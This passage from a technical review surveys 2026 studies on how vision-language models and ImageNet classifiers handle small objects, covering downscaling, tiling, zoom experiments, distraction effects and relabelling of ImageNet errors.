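Vohra and Xu tested how well seven models read text of different sizes. Each image showed a random five-character code in black on a small white label, on a plain grey canvas, with a thick red ring around the label so that the model didn't have to search for it. The capital letters were between 4 and 128 pixels tall. They repeated the same letter heights on four canvas sizes, from 1,024 by 768 to 8,000 by 6,000 pixels, and fitted a curve to find the height at which a model reads half of the codes without error.

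The table gives that height, in pixels of the original image, at the default settings:

| Model | 1,024-pixel canvas | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.8 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 to 6 | 4.2 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
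| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

On the smallest canvas, which no service shrinks, every model could read letters 6 pixels tall or smaller. The smallest letters in the test were 4 pixels tall, so the best models might be able to read even smaller ones. On the largest canvas, the letters had to be about three times as tall.

For Claude, the shrinking accounts for most of this. Vohra and Xu applied the limits of the earlier Claude models to the new ones, which cut the pixels per side by a factor of 1.74 on the two largest canvases. If only shrinking mattered, letters would have to be 1.74 times as tall. The measured factor on the largest canvas was 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet, but on the 4,096-pixel canvas it was only about 1.55 for both.

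The 12-pixel letters that Sonnet read are about 3.3 pixels tall when they reach the model, or 0.12 of a token's height. A single token can evidently carry enough detail to tell letters apart, so a model can recognise an object smaller than a token.

Qwen is the exception. Its hosting service leaves the three smaller canvases at full size, so the letters lost no detail, yet the letter height Qwen needed still rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels. This might be because the larger canvas produces many more tokens, but the test can't confirm it.

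### Questions about small objects in real photographs

Vohra and Xu then gave the models 601 multiple-choice questions from three existing tests about small details in large photos. The photos included everyday scenes, satellite images and surveillance footage. Every question had an extra option saying that the photo didn't show enough detail, and choosing it counted as wrong.

The researchers sent each photo whole and in pieces cut from the original file. In one method, they sent an overview plus four or nine overlapping tiles. In the *two-step zoom*, the model first selected a region and then received it with the overview. The table shows accuracy in percent.

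| Model | Whole photo | Up to nine tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2 | 73.7 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1 | 80.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7 | 83.7 | 82.2 |

Tiles added 11.1 to 14.5 points for Claude and Gemini. The two-step zoom did about as well with roughly 40% of the image tokens. Gemini's highest resolution setting added only 5.5 points for Flash-Lite and 3.7 for Flash.

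The OpenAI scores for whole photos mostly reflect rejected photos, which counted as wrong answers. The service rejected the photo for 215 of the 601 questions, and Sol scored 79.0% on the rest.

Tiles helped even on the 304 photos that Claude received at full size, adding 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. On the photos that the service had shrunk, they added 16.8 and 17.2 points respectively. Besides countering the shrinking, tiles give the object a larger share of each image, an effect that the next section discusses.

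These are small and mid-sized models, and each answered every question once at a low reasoning level. The vendors' strongest models might lose less accuracy.

### What a model answers when the detail is gone

For some questions, a model was wrong with the whole photo but right with tiles from the same photo. In most of these cases the whole photo had probably lost the detail, though chance explains a few, since answers also changed in the other direction. Vohra and Xu compared what the models answered to the whole photo, and how confident they reported being on a scale from 0 to 100:

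| Model | Answered that it couldn't tell | Wrong, confidence below 70 | Wrong, confidence 70 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49% | 46% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 0% | 43% |

Claude and Gemini models gave "don't know" answers about equally often. When they gave a wrong answer, Claude models usually reported low confidence, while Gemini models always reported high confidence.

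The difference seems to depend on the task. None of the seven models, including Gemini, regularly claimed to have read a printed code when it was far too small to read. Vohra and Xu suggest that multiple choice invites guessing because it always offers a plausible answer, whereas nobody can guess five random characters. Naming an object is probably more like multiple choice, because a model shown a blurry dog can always name a plausible breed.

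### Why checking the size in advance missed most of the gain

Since the resizing rules are public or measurable, a program should be able to calculate whether a detail will survive resizing before it sends the photo. Vohra and Xu built a check that assumed the relevant detail was 16 pixels tall, the height of small but ordinary text, and compared this with the letter height the model can read half the time. If the detail would be readable, their program sent the whole photo.

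For Claude and Gemini, the check sent the whole photo for at least 96% of the questions, and accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower than with tiling. A 16-pixel detail nearly always passed because the check used letter heights of at most about 14 pixels, even on a photo of 7,680 by 4,320 pixels.

A more serious problem is that the threshold was based on letters. In V\*, the only one of the three tests that marks object locations, the typical object measures 36 pixels across its shorter side, more than twice the size used in the check. Yet tiles still raised Claude's and Gemini's accuracy on V\* by 8 to 18 points. An object can therefore be much larger than the smallest readable letter and still be too small for the model to answer the question. The threshold is also lenient, since the model still fails half the time at that size.

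Lowering the assumed size to 8 pixels recovered about half of the gain for Claude and Flash-Lite, and a quarter for Flash. For Claude, it worked better to send the whole photo first, and tiles only if the reply was unsure. Haiku then scored 72.4% and Sonnet 82.9%, within 1.4 points of always tiling, with 62–70% of the image tokens. The same method left Gemini 2.7 to 3.7 points behind always tiling, because its confident wrong answers never triggered the second attempt.

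### Finding every copy of a small symbol

*Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) tests 12 models on a different task, using about 187,000 requests. The model receives an image and a picture of one example, such as a socket symbol on a building plan, and has to return the position of every copy in the image. A position counts as correct if it lies within half an object's width of the true centre. The main measure is *recall*, the share of copies the model finds.

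They attribute missed objects to $S$, the number of tokens along each side of an object, and $L$, the amount a single request has to search and report.

Recall rose gradually with $S$, without a sharp threshold. On artificial images with eight targets and eight look-alikes, models found half of the targets at values of $S$ ranging from below 0.3 to 1.28. When the researchers raised the number of tokens Gemini 3.8 used for the same picture, its recall for 8-pixel targets rose from 0.44 to 0.54 and then to 0.71.

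The $S$ required for 0.9 recall and precision (the share of reported positions that are correct) fell from 0.76 for Gemini 3.8 to 0.29 for Gemini 4, although both models receive the same number of tokens per image. A single figure for the smallest recognisable object would therefore soon be out of date.

The effect of $L$ appeared when $S$ stayed the same and the request became larger. Qwen3-VL found both targets when there were two, but only 22% of them when there were 96. Recall can also fall when there are few targets. When Shi and colleagues packed eight tiles of a drawing into one image for GPT-5.6, recall fell from 0.77 to 0.47, although the typical packed image contained only four targets. Newer models can handle more targets. With 96 targets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a recall of 0.57, while Sonnet 5.5 found all of them, and GPT-6.1 showed no drop even at 324.

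A classifier reports only one name, so the reporting part of $L$ hardly matters for it, but it still has to find the object among everything else.

### The price of seeing a small object

One of the drawings measures 11,236 by 7,698 pixels, and its symbols are 74 pixels wide. OpenAI's default would reject it, since it needs about 84,800 patches, and it exceeds Claude's limit of 8,000 pixels per side. Suppose someone shrinks it to fit 2,500 tokens of 32 by 32 pixels. The model then receives at most 2.56 million of the drawing's 86.5 million pixels, so every length shrinks by the factor

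$$s = \sqrt{\frac{2.56}{86.5}} \approx 0.172$$

The symbols arrive about 12.7 pixels wide. Dividing by 32 gives $S = 0.40$.

How many tokens would it take to show them larger? A square object that spans $S$ tokens per side covers $S^2$ tokens. An image of $W$ by $H$ pixels has room for $WH/m^2$ objects of side $m$, placed edge to edge, and since the model has to look everywhere, all of that area needs tokens at the same density:

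$$T = \frac{WH}{m^2}\,S^2$$

The drawing has room for about 15,800 symbols. At $S = 0.40$ the formula gives back the 2,500 tokens. At $S = 1.5$, the level that Shi and colleagues recommend, it gives about 35,500. Making the symbols 3.75 times as wide takes 14 times as many tokens, because the image needs more tokens along both its width and its height. Raising $S$ by a factor $a$ multiplies the tokens by $a^2$, so doubling a service's token limit raises $S$ for a whole image by only 41%.

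Shi and colleagues argue that better models can lower the $S$ they need but are still bound by this formula, because images can be any size while the limit per request is fixed. A model that zooms by itself also has to process the area it searches. A photo with one object in a known place needs much less processing, because a single crop is enough.

### When splitting an image is safe

Splitting an image into tiles can also make recognition worse. Shi and colleagues prove that tiling cannot lower expected recall if objects appear at least as large in every tile as in the whole image and neighbouring tiles overlap by the width of one object. Every object then appears complete in at least one tile, with at least as many tokens as before and less of the surrounding image.

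The proof assumes that extra tokens per object don't hurt the model's performance and that removing other content doesn't either. In a controlled test of eight models, 24 of 40 comparisons showed a significant effect in the predicted direction and none contradicted the assumptions. Outside that test, the first assumption sometimes failed for OpenAI models given very large images. GPT-5.6's score on full drawings, which combines recall and precision, fell from 0.89 to 0.33 when the researchers used its high-resolution mode instead of shrinking the drawings to 1,600 pixels.

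The overlap matters because a two-by-two split without it cuts through 9–19% of the targets. The other condition is easier to break by accident. One common method rescales a drawing so that its symbols are 44 pixels wide and then cuts it into tiles. On the large drawing, this raises $S$ from 0.40 to about 1.4. On a smaller drawing of 2,489 by 1,301 pixels, the symbols already had an $S$ of 2.86, so the same method reduced it to 1.40, and GPT-5.4's recall fell from 1.00 to 0.75.

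Splits that follow the conditions at $S = 1.5$ or more gave these results on 34 architectural drawings:

| Model | Recall, whole drawing | Recall, split drawing | Input tokens, relative to whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 8.6 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 5.2 times |
| Gemini 4 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 7.5 times |
| Gemini 3.8 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 7.6 times |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.37 | 0.56 | 6.1 times |

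The gains are statistically significant for the two Gemini models and Qwen3-VL. The whole drawings were at most 1,600 pixels on the long side, but Claude accepts up to 2,576, so sending it a larger whole image might achieve part of its gain at a lower price.

The guarantee doesn't hold for every kind of object. A symbol on a plan looks the same whatever surrounds it, and the model has an example to compare it with. But models recognise some classes, such as balance beam, partly from their setting, so removing content may well make them harder to recognise. Splitting a photograph into tiles also produces several names, and a further step is needed to choose among them.

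### From reading and locating to naming a class

These tests measure reading, question answering and locating, but not the ability to choose an object's class from a long list. The printed codes have high contrast and a red ring around them. The photo questions specify what to look for, and the example picture lets a model match a shape without identifying the object. To name a class, a model must choose which object to name and distinguish it from similar classes, often by details much smaller than the object. A dog that spans 1.5 tokens may be easy to find but too small to identify by breed.

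Models therefore probably need a larger object than these tests indicate to make fine distinctions, such as between breeds, but they may recognise a smaller one when the setting makes it easy to guess.

Vision-language models need few pixels to recognise simple shapes. *The Last Visible Pixel* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2026) tested them on letters, shapes and small pictures of objects, 4 to 48 pixels across, placed on canvases of 448 by 448 pixels, which the services don't shrink. Recognition stopped improving at about 12 pixels, where a target fills 0.07% of the canvas. The hidden-digit networks of 2019 needed about four times that share, though they had to learn the task from some 11,000 images. The vision-language models still had difficulty counting the targets or putting them in order, even at larger sizes.

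*Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the test closest to classification. It has 18,204 four-option questions about objects of at most 1,024 pixels in area (32 by 32 if square) in driving, aerial and underwater scenes. The best of 15 models, GPT-5.2, answered 59.0% correctly, compared with 82.5% for people, but both figures include questions about counting and locating objects. The human scores are all multiples of small fractions such as 1/21 and 1/25, which suggests that people answered only about 50 questions of each type. The models are also older than those in the two autumn studies.

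One type of question asks for the category of a small object. On driving scenes, people scored 90.5%. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, scored 71.7%, and the much larger GPT-5.2 scored 61.1%.

GPT-5.2's scores on two sets of aerial photos differ even more, at 89.3% on AI-TOD and 55.3% on VisDrone. Both sets have the same upper limit on object size, and their images are small enough that OpenAI's service keeps them at full resolution. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to VisDrone's cluttered streets and partly hidden objects. The category lists probably contribute too. AI-TOD's categories, such as ship, bridge and storage tank, are easy to tell apart, while VisDrone distinguishes a car from a van, a tricycle from an "awning-tricycle", and a "pedestrian" from a "person". The wrong options came at random from the same list, so some questions may have offered two names that fit the object.

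## Whether zooming helps by enlarging the object or by removing its surroundings

The gains from tiles and two-step zoom in *Know When to Zoom* could come from restored detail, from the extra tokens on the object or from the removal of its surroundings. At least four explanations are possible, and each makes its own prediction:

- **Lost detail.** The model never received the pixels it needed. If so, only a crop from the original file should help.
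- **Too few tokens.** The pixels arrived, but the object covered too few tokens for the model to make use of them. Enlarging the pixels that the model already had should then help, although this adds no information.
- **Distraction.** Other things in the picture interfered. Hiding them should then help even if the object stays the same size.
- **Unused evidence.** The tokens already contained the answer, but the language model didn't draw on them. Giving it the same tokens again, without the rest, should then help.

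(The second explanation overlaps with unfamiliar size, because an enlarged object is often also closer to the sizes the model saw in training.)

### The case for distraction

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *HiDe* that zooming helps mainly by removing the object's surroundings. They tested enlarging and cropping separately on V\*, a set of questions about small details in large photos.

Enlarging whole photos without cropping did not steadily improve the accuracy of either Qwen2.5-VL or InternVL3, and sometimes lowered it on questions about several objects. In one example the object reached the same size as in a successful zoom, but the model still gave the wrong answer.

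Next they kept the photo's size fixed and blanked out more and more of the area outside the annotated objects, in 100 steps. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose as the background disappeared. It rose further when they trimmed the blank areas, which left fewer tokens, and fell when they added more blank space.

They infer that zooming works mainly because cropping removes the background. Enlarging the whole photo did not help and blanking out the background did, which is the opposite of what they would expect if object size were the obstacle.

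One problem with this inference is that enlarging the whole photo gives more tokens to the object but also to the background that competes with it. Blanking out the background also indicates where the object is, which could help a model that had the evidence but failed to use it, even if the background had never interfered.

The method that Liu and colleagues built on this analysis also leaves the clutter in view. It uses the model's own attention to find the relevant regions, pastes them close together on a new image, and gives the model both that image and the original photo. InternVL3's accuracy on V\* rose from 80.6% to 91.6%.

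Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, found much the same about enlargement when they tested ten models on 1,000 questions from five general test sets. They enlarged whole images by factors of 1.5 to 6. Several models improved at 1.5 and then declined, and others declined from the start. On V\*, every model they tested did better when they replaced everything irrelevant to the question with white, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' masking result.

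Schild and de Melo's results on blank space are less favourable to the distraction account. Placing an image on a larger white canvas lowered accuracy by at most 10%, and hardly at all in models that accept images at their original size. Padding in only one direction adds fewer tokens but lowered accuracy by 5–18%, so the number of blank tokens can't fully explain the losses. They attribute this drop to the unusual shape of the padded images, which disturbs the codes that mark each token's position.

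Depending on the model and how the images were changed, 29–49% of the initially wrong answers became right, although the changed images contained no new information. Many right answers also became wrong. Some of the corrections must be luck, especially on questions with few possible answers.

### Varying size and distractors separately

Artificial images let an experimenter change one property at a time. *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) did this with printed numbers on a white background, testing five open models that are now several generations old.

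The study began with real photos, on which all seven models tested, including GPT-4V, were less accurate when the question concerned a smaller object or piece of text. But the photos with the smallest text also contained about twice as many other pieces of text as those with the largest (14.9 compared with 7.6), so the effects of size and distraction were hard to separate.

The first test with the printed numbers varied the detail but kept the size constant, by shrinking each number and enlarging it again. Accuracy improved as the shrunken number's font size rose to about 8, which is roughly where people can read the blurred number too. Further detail made no difference.

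They then enlarged text of exactly that quality by up to 5.5 times. This added no detail, and the canvas contained nothing else, but most of the models read the enlarged numbers better. Only Qwen-VL-Chat, which had trained on a great deal of text, showed no such trend. If the smaller numbers covered too few tokens, that would explain the improvement. Dilution by blank tokens might also explain it, since the enlarged number filled more of the canvas.

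Finally, they kept the target unchanged and added up to nine other numbers. Accuracy fell for every model. Qwen-VL-Chat made no errors at font size 12, however many numbers there were, but lost 10 points at size 8. Distractors that don't affect a model when the target is large can evidently cause errors when the target is small, so the two explanations aren't mutually exclusive.

More recent models still use more reasoning on crowded images, even when they make no mistakes. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) counted the reasoning tokens that two models, one of them GPT-5.5, used before answering. The task was to find a target among 16 or 32 small letters. Blurring the letters without changing the layout never led to a wrong answer. Sharp letters took at least as many tokens as mildly blurred ones, and only the strongest blur increased the number. Most of the reasoning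 was therefore used for searching rather than for making out small shapes.

### Eight second looks at the same photo

In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) separate the four explanations most thoroughly. They tested 7- or 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 on V\*, ZoomBench, and questions about text in photos.

Each model first answered a question from a whole photo shrunk by a known amount. At the greatest reduction, the photo had one-seventeenth as many pixels as the original, so every length was about a quarter as long. If the answer was wrong, the researchers added a crop of the annotated region from the original file. The crop corrected 2,753 failures, counting each combination of model, question and shrinkage separately. For each of these failures, the researchers then tested whether a second look that needed less computation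 would have been enough.

1. **Reuse.** The model receives the region's tokens from the first look again, either in addition to the whole photo or alone. The image encoder does no new work.
2. **Isolation.** The researchers cover everything outside the region, or cut the region out of the shrunken photo and show it again at the same size.
3. **Enlargement.** They cut the region out of the shrunken photo and enlarge it. The object covers more tokens, but the model gets no detail that it didn't have before.
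4. **New pixels.** They use the crop from the original file.

These four steps include eight variants, because there are three ways to reuse tokens and three to isolate the region.

Each second look was compared with a control that applied the same operation to a random region of the same size, placed away from the target where possible. The control was needed because a second image lengthens the input and makes the model answer again, and Schild and de Melo's flipped answers show that this alone can turn a wrong answer into a right one. A correction counted only if the random region didn't also produce it.

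The table shows the percentage of failures that each second look corrected on V\* and ZoomBench, for photos shrunk by a factor of two or more. Each range covers the three models.

| Second look | Target region | Random region |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the region's tokens after the whole photo | 4–9 | 1–4 |
| Region's tokens alone | 13–25 | 7–14 |
| Cover everything else | 23–38 | 9–15 |
| Add a crop of the shrunken photo, same size | 20–27 | 2–4 |
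| Add a crop of the original, shrunk to that size | 20–27 | 1–4 |
| Add a crop of the shrunken photo, enlarged | 65–74 | 1–2 |

In the third row, where everything except a random region was covered, the models still got 9–15% of the questions right even though the target was usually hidden. Without this control, these lucky answers would have looked like evidence for distraction.

The fourth and fifth rows are almost identical, so better pixels did not help while the crop stayed small. Enlarging the same crop raised the success rate by 38 to 52 points, depending on the model. Both crops exclude the surroundings and neither contains new detail, so the difference comes from the enlargement.

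Across all three test sets, enlarging the pixels the model had already received corrected 47–73% of the failures, even after 17-fold shrinkage. Enlarging random regions corrected only 1–3%. Lost detail therefore did not cause most of these failures.

Ge and colleagues also assigned each failure to the least demanding step that corrected it. After 17-fold shrinkage, new pixels were necessary for 23% of the failures on V\*, 41% on ZoomBench and 50% on the text questions, on average over the models. After fourfold shrinkage, the figures were 12%, 23% and 23%.

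The examples differ in what the model needed. For a dog, isolating the region was enough. The purple of a bag was visible in the small crop, but the model named the color correctly only when the crop was larger. The model answered "bird" for an object on a boat's sail until it was given the original pixels, which showed a spider.

The amount of enlargement also mattered. Enlarging already-seen pixels kept helping with objects until the crop reached 6 to 12 times its original side length, but with text the benefit levelled off by 4 times, and further enlargement made reading worse. Crops from the original file reach their full detail at about 4 times, yet showing objects at 8 times corrected another 8–27% of the failures. If any amount of enlargement is allowed, only 6–32% of the failures after 17-fold shrinkage needed new pixels, so the 23–50% figure is an upper bound.

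Reusing tokens helped the least. This is only weak evidence against the fourth explanation, because Ge and colleagues tried only the simplest way of reusing them. Other ways of routing the information through the model might recover more.

### Why both studies can be right

Liu and colleagues found no steady gain from enlargement, while Ge and colleagues found a large one. Both tested Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 on V\*, but they enlarged different things.

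A shrunken photo might become 16 × 16 = 256 tokens, with the relevant region covering 3 × 3 = 9 of them, or 3.5%. Enlarging the whole photo fourfold in each dimension gives the region 144 of 4,096 tokens, which is still 3.5%. Adding a 256-token enlarged crop of the region to the original photo instead makes the total 512, of which 265 show the region, or 52%. Both methods give the region more tokens, but only the crop increases its share.

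Together, the two studies cover all four combinations of size and surroundings:

| | Surroundings kept | Surroundings removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Object at its original size** | Starting point | Some failures corrected |
| **Object enlarged** | No steady gain | Most failures corrected |

This pattern suggests that enlargement works well only if the background doesn't grow with the object. But the pattern comes from separate experiments that started from photos that had lost different amounts of detail.

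That difference also helps reconcile the results. Ge and colleagues found that the least demanding remedy that works depends on how much the photo has been shrunk. For InternVL3 on V\*, reuse or isolation was enough to fix 38% of the failures when photos were shrunk 17-fold and 71% when they were shrunk 2.8-fold. The share that needed new pixels fell from 24% to zero. They place Liu and colleagues' masking result near the low-shrinkage end, where the model receives the photo at close to full size.

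In 304 cases, the zoom helped the same model on the same question at both 17-fold and fourfold shrinkage. The share of these cases that needed new pixels was 45% at 17-fold shrinkage and 16% at fourfold. Target size had no clear effect on this share for objects, but small targets were more likely to need enlargement.

These shares classify each error by the simplest step that corrected it, which doesn't always identify the cause. If covering the background corrects an error, it counts under isolation even if enlarging the object would have corrected it too. Enlargement usually corrected these errors as well. In every group, at most 13% of cases were solved by a simpler step but not by enlargement. Near full size, the results therefore show that removing the surroundings is often enough, but not that enlargement is useless.

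### The same separation in larger models

The models in both studies are small and open. Shi and colleagues ran a similar comparison on larger ones, using twelve artificial images that each contained 48 copies of a symbol and 48 look-alikes. They measured recall on the whole image, then on crops at the same scale, then on crops at twice the scale. They also tested enlarged crops from a copy of the image that they had first shrunk fourfold. The table shows the gain in recall from each step for six of the eight models.

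| Model | Removing the surroundings | Enlarging the crop | Restoring the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | +0.39 | +0.03 | +0.28 |
| GPT-6.1 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.17 | −0.03 | +0.49 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.26 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Gemini 3.8 | +0.28 | +0.20 | +0.40 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.00 | +0.46 | +0.58 |

Which step helps most depends on the model. Qwen3-VL gained only from enlargement, while GPT-5.6 gained almost only from the removal of surroundings. GPT-6.1 gained little from either, partly because it already found 91% of the symbols in the whole image. The values in the last column are large for every model, which confirms that models do worse when an image has actually lost detail. The other gains are uncertain because there were only twelve images. Sonnet's gain of 0.17, for instance, could be due to chance.

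The type of image also matters, since GPT-5.6 gained mainly from the smaller view on the artificial images but from enlargement on architectural drawings. Shi and colleagues also let two models zoom into 14 large drawings by themselves and varied what the zoom tool returned. Crops at the original scale gave no significant gain. Enlarging these crops raised GPT-5.6's score, which combines recall and precision, by 0.11, and restoring the detail added only 0.01. Claude Sonnet 5.5 clearly benefited only from the restored detail, which raised its score by 0.09.

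Part of the benefit of removing surroundings comes from having fewer copies to report, which hardly matters when a model names only one object.

### Failures that a zoom doesn't correct, and errors it creates

Ge and colleagues studied only failures that a perfectly placed zoom corrects, so their percentages don't describe errors in general. On ZoomBench, when images were shrunk 17-fold, the three models answered only 39–47% of the questions correctly, even with the correct crop from the original file. The remaining errors must have other causes or need a different crop.

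Zooming also requires knowing where the object is. When the models chose the region themselves in the most strongly shrunken photos, their boxes covered the centre of the target in only 19–62% of cases. With these boxes, 33–78% of the failures remained uncorrected after every second look. In photos that have lost this much detail, finding the object can be a bigger obstacle than recognising it.

Zooming can also turn a right answer wrong. This happened on 2–4% of the V\* questions and 3–6% of the ZoomBench questions, and Ge and colleagues left these cases out of the analysis. For Qwen3-VL on text questions at full resolution, zooming turned 39 right answers wrong and corrected 19 wrong ones, and overall accuracy stayed at about 75%.

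*LookWise* (2026) gives an example in which adding a crop led to an error. Asked what is prohibited on a street, a model correctly answered "speeding". After it also received a crop of the sign reading "slow down", it answered "slow down". The crop drew the model's attention to the right place, but the most prominent words there were not the answer.

### What should carry over to classifiers

None of these experiments required a model to choose from a long list of classes. Some of the findings should still apply to ordinary classifiers, but there are reasons to doubt that others do.

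Lost detail should matter in the same way, because the loss occurs before the model receives the picture. The standard preparation cuts the number of pixels in a 500 by 375 photo by about half. In the range that Ge and colleagues tested, such mild shrinkage rarely made new pixels necessary. The same preparation cuts the number of pixels in a 12-megapixel photo by a factor of about 137, far outside that range.

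Giving an object more tokens probably also helps vision transformers, since vision-language models use similar image encoders. Enlarging the whole image without adding detail did not help vision transformers in Bruce's tests either. But a vision-language model can receive an enlarged crop alongside the full photo, whereas an ordinary classifier takes only one image, so the crop has to replace the photo and any clues in the surroundings are lost.

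The finding about distraction is the hardest to apply to image classification, because the questions in these tests specify an object and a classifier gets no such instruction. Covering everything except the labelled object would reveal which object the label names. As with cropping, a correct answer would then not show whether the original mistake was a recognition error or a selection error.

Something similar to unused evidence can occur in classifiers. An experimenter can test for it by checking whether the correct class scores highest in the object's cells on Karjauv's maps, instead of repeating the object's tokens.

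ImageNet's annotated boxes would allow the whole series to be run on misclassified photographs, with a random box of equal size serving as the control. In a crowded photograph, the random box may contain another object from the list, and the classifier may name it correctly. The control therefore has to measure how often the classifier gives the original label for the random box, rather than any acceptable label.

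## How these failures differ from wrong and missing labels

When a model's answer doesn't match the reference label, the picture and its label can be in any of four situations:

- **Wrong label.** The label names something that isn't in the picture. Volkov and colleagues show a photograph of a suspension bridge that ImageNet labels "pier".
- **Incomplete label.** The label is right, but the picture also shows other classes on the list. A photograph with the label "barbershop" also shows a vase and a wall clock, so a model that answers "wall clock" counts as wrong.
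- **Missed target.** The label is right and complete, but the model names something else. For instance, it calls a lone ant on a bare wall a cricket.
- **Undecidable picture.** Nothing in the picture settles the class. White cream on someone's skin could be sunscreen or body paint, and annotators have to guess from the beach or the festival in the background.

An error on a small object is usually a missed target. In the hidden-digit test, every label was correct, so every such error had to be a missed target. But if even the original file shows too little of the object to identify it, the picture is undecidable.

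Close-ups divide in a similar way. If a whole dog fills the frame and the model names the wrong breed, the model has misclassified it. If the image shows only folds of red cloth that could belong to a shower curtain or a theatre curtain, the correct label can't be determined from the image. If it shows a close view of a wheel on a sports car, and only "wheel" or only "sports car" counts as correct, the label is incomplete.

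Most errors on ancillary objects involve incomplete labels, because the object the model predicts is usually also in the image, so the prediction is arguably not a mistake. Sometimes, though, the more prominent object has no class. *When does dough become a bagel?* shows a picture of a chinchilla labeled "syringe". ImageNet has no chinchilla class, and the model predicted "hamster". That would be wrong even with complete labels, so it counts as a missed target, although the model may just have classified the animal instead of the syringe.

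An object's size or prominence doesn't affect whether its label is correct, but a correct label can look wrong if the people checking it overlook a small object and conclude that it isn't there.

### What relabelling changed

Kisel and colleagues used trained annotators to relabel 31,250 ImageNet validation images, and later extended the relabeling to all 50,000. The annotators could give an image several labels or none.

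| What the annotators found | 31,250 images | All 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| The original label and no other class | 51.8% | 57.4% |
| The original label and other classes | 34.4% | 30.6% |
| Other classes, but not the original label | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| No class from the list | 4.3% | 3.8% |

In the smaller set, 37.9% of the images have several classes, including some images from the third row. The second row contains the incomplete labels. The last two rows are wrong labels, which total about 14% and 12% in the two sets. The table can't show missed targets or undecidable images, because these depend on the model or on how willing an annotator is to guess.

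The full relabelling also helps to explain why crowded pictures go with errors. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues had found that original labels and models tend to fail on the same kinds of picture. But wrong labels are about as common in pictures with several classes (8.3%) as in pictures with one (8.8%), so crowded pictures differ mainly in having incomplete labels. (A picture with more accepted labels also has more chances to include the original one, which makes this comparison a little generous to crowded pictures.)

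Better labels changed the measured accuracy of different models by −0.1 to +10.8 points. The table shows accuracy in percent on the 31,250 images. The last two columns are calculated from the share of images each model got right under both sets of labels.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | Right only by the original | Right only by the new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 37.1 | 47.9 | 1.3 | 12.2 |
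| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0 | 70.6 | 2.6 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7 | 76.7 | 2.9 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4 | 82.4 | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| SigLIP 2, giant version | 84.1 | 87.1 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.2 | 88.9 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| EVA-02 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 5.8 | 5.7 |

EVA-02's accuracy hardly changed, but more than a tenth of its results did, in almost equal numbers from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Under the new labels, 57% of its apparent errors no longer counted as errors, compared with 41% of GPT-4o's and 19% of PaliGemma 2's. Up to 4.3 points of the last column come from images with no listed class, where Kisel and colleagues counted any answer as correct. These images don't explain the whole effect, since Volkov and colleagues left them out and GPT-5.4 still gained 5.1 points.

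More than two-thirds of EVA-02's remaining errors are on 2,972 images, less than a tenth of the set, where annotators rejected the original label but found other listed classes. EVA-02 gave the rejected label on about 1,800 of these images, and GPT-4o did so on about 1,130.

One explanation is that EVA-02 learned ImageNet's labelling mistakes from the training images. Northcutt and colleagues found a similar pattern on 1,428 images whose labels crowd workers had corrected. NASNet-Large, a strong network, gave the original, wrong label for 19.6% of them and the correct one for 66.3%. The much weaker ResNet-18 gave the wrong label for 6.5% and the correct one for 82.4%. The comparison may favour ResNet-18, because the corrected labels came from the predictions of ResNet-50, a larger network of the same family.

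The other explanation is that EVA-02 was right and the annotators missed something. Kisel and colleagues had annotators review the disputed images again with four anonymous suggestions: the original label, the new labels, and the answers of GPT-4o and SigLIP 2. When an image had one new label and GPT-4o gave a different answer, annotators judged the new label completely wrong 50.6% of the time. These were the hardest images in the set, so the rate could be very different for the rest. But for a disputed image, one careful review by a trained annotator is weak evidence that the original label was wrong.

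### How reviewers sorted the remaining errors

Before these relabellings, researchers had examined the mistakes of strong classifiers one at a time. For *When does dough become a bagel?*, a panel of five reviewed 676 apparent mistakes that a vision transformer with three billion parameters made on 20,000 images, even though each image already had a set of accepted labels. The panel excused 298 of these because the answer was correct or unclear, or the original label was at fault. They sorted the other 378 into four categories.

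Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote software to do the same job and ran it on 962 models. The table compares the software's results with the panel's for the same 378 mistakes.

| Category | Meaning | Panel | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | The model confuses two similar classes | 242 | 224 |
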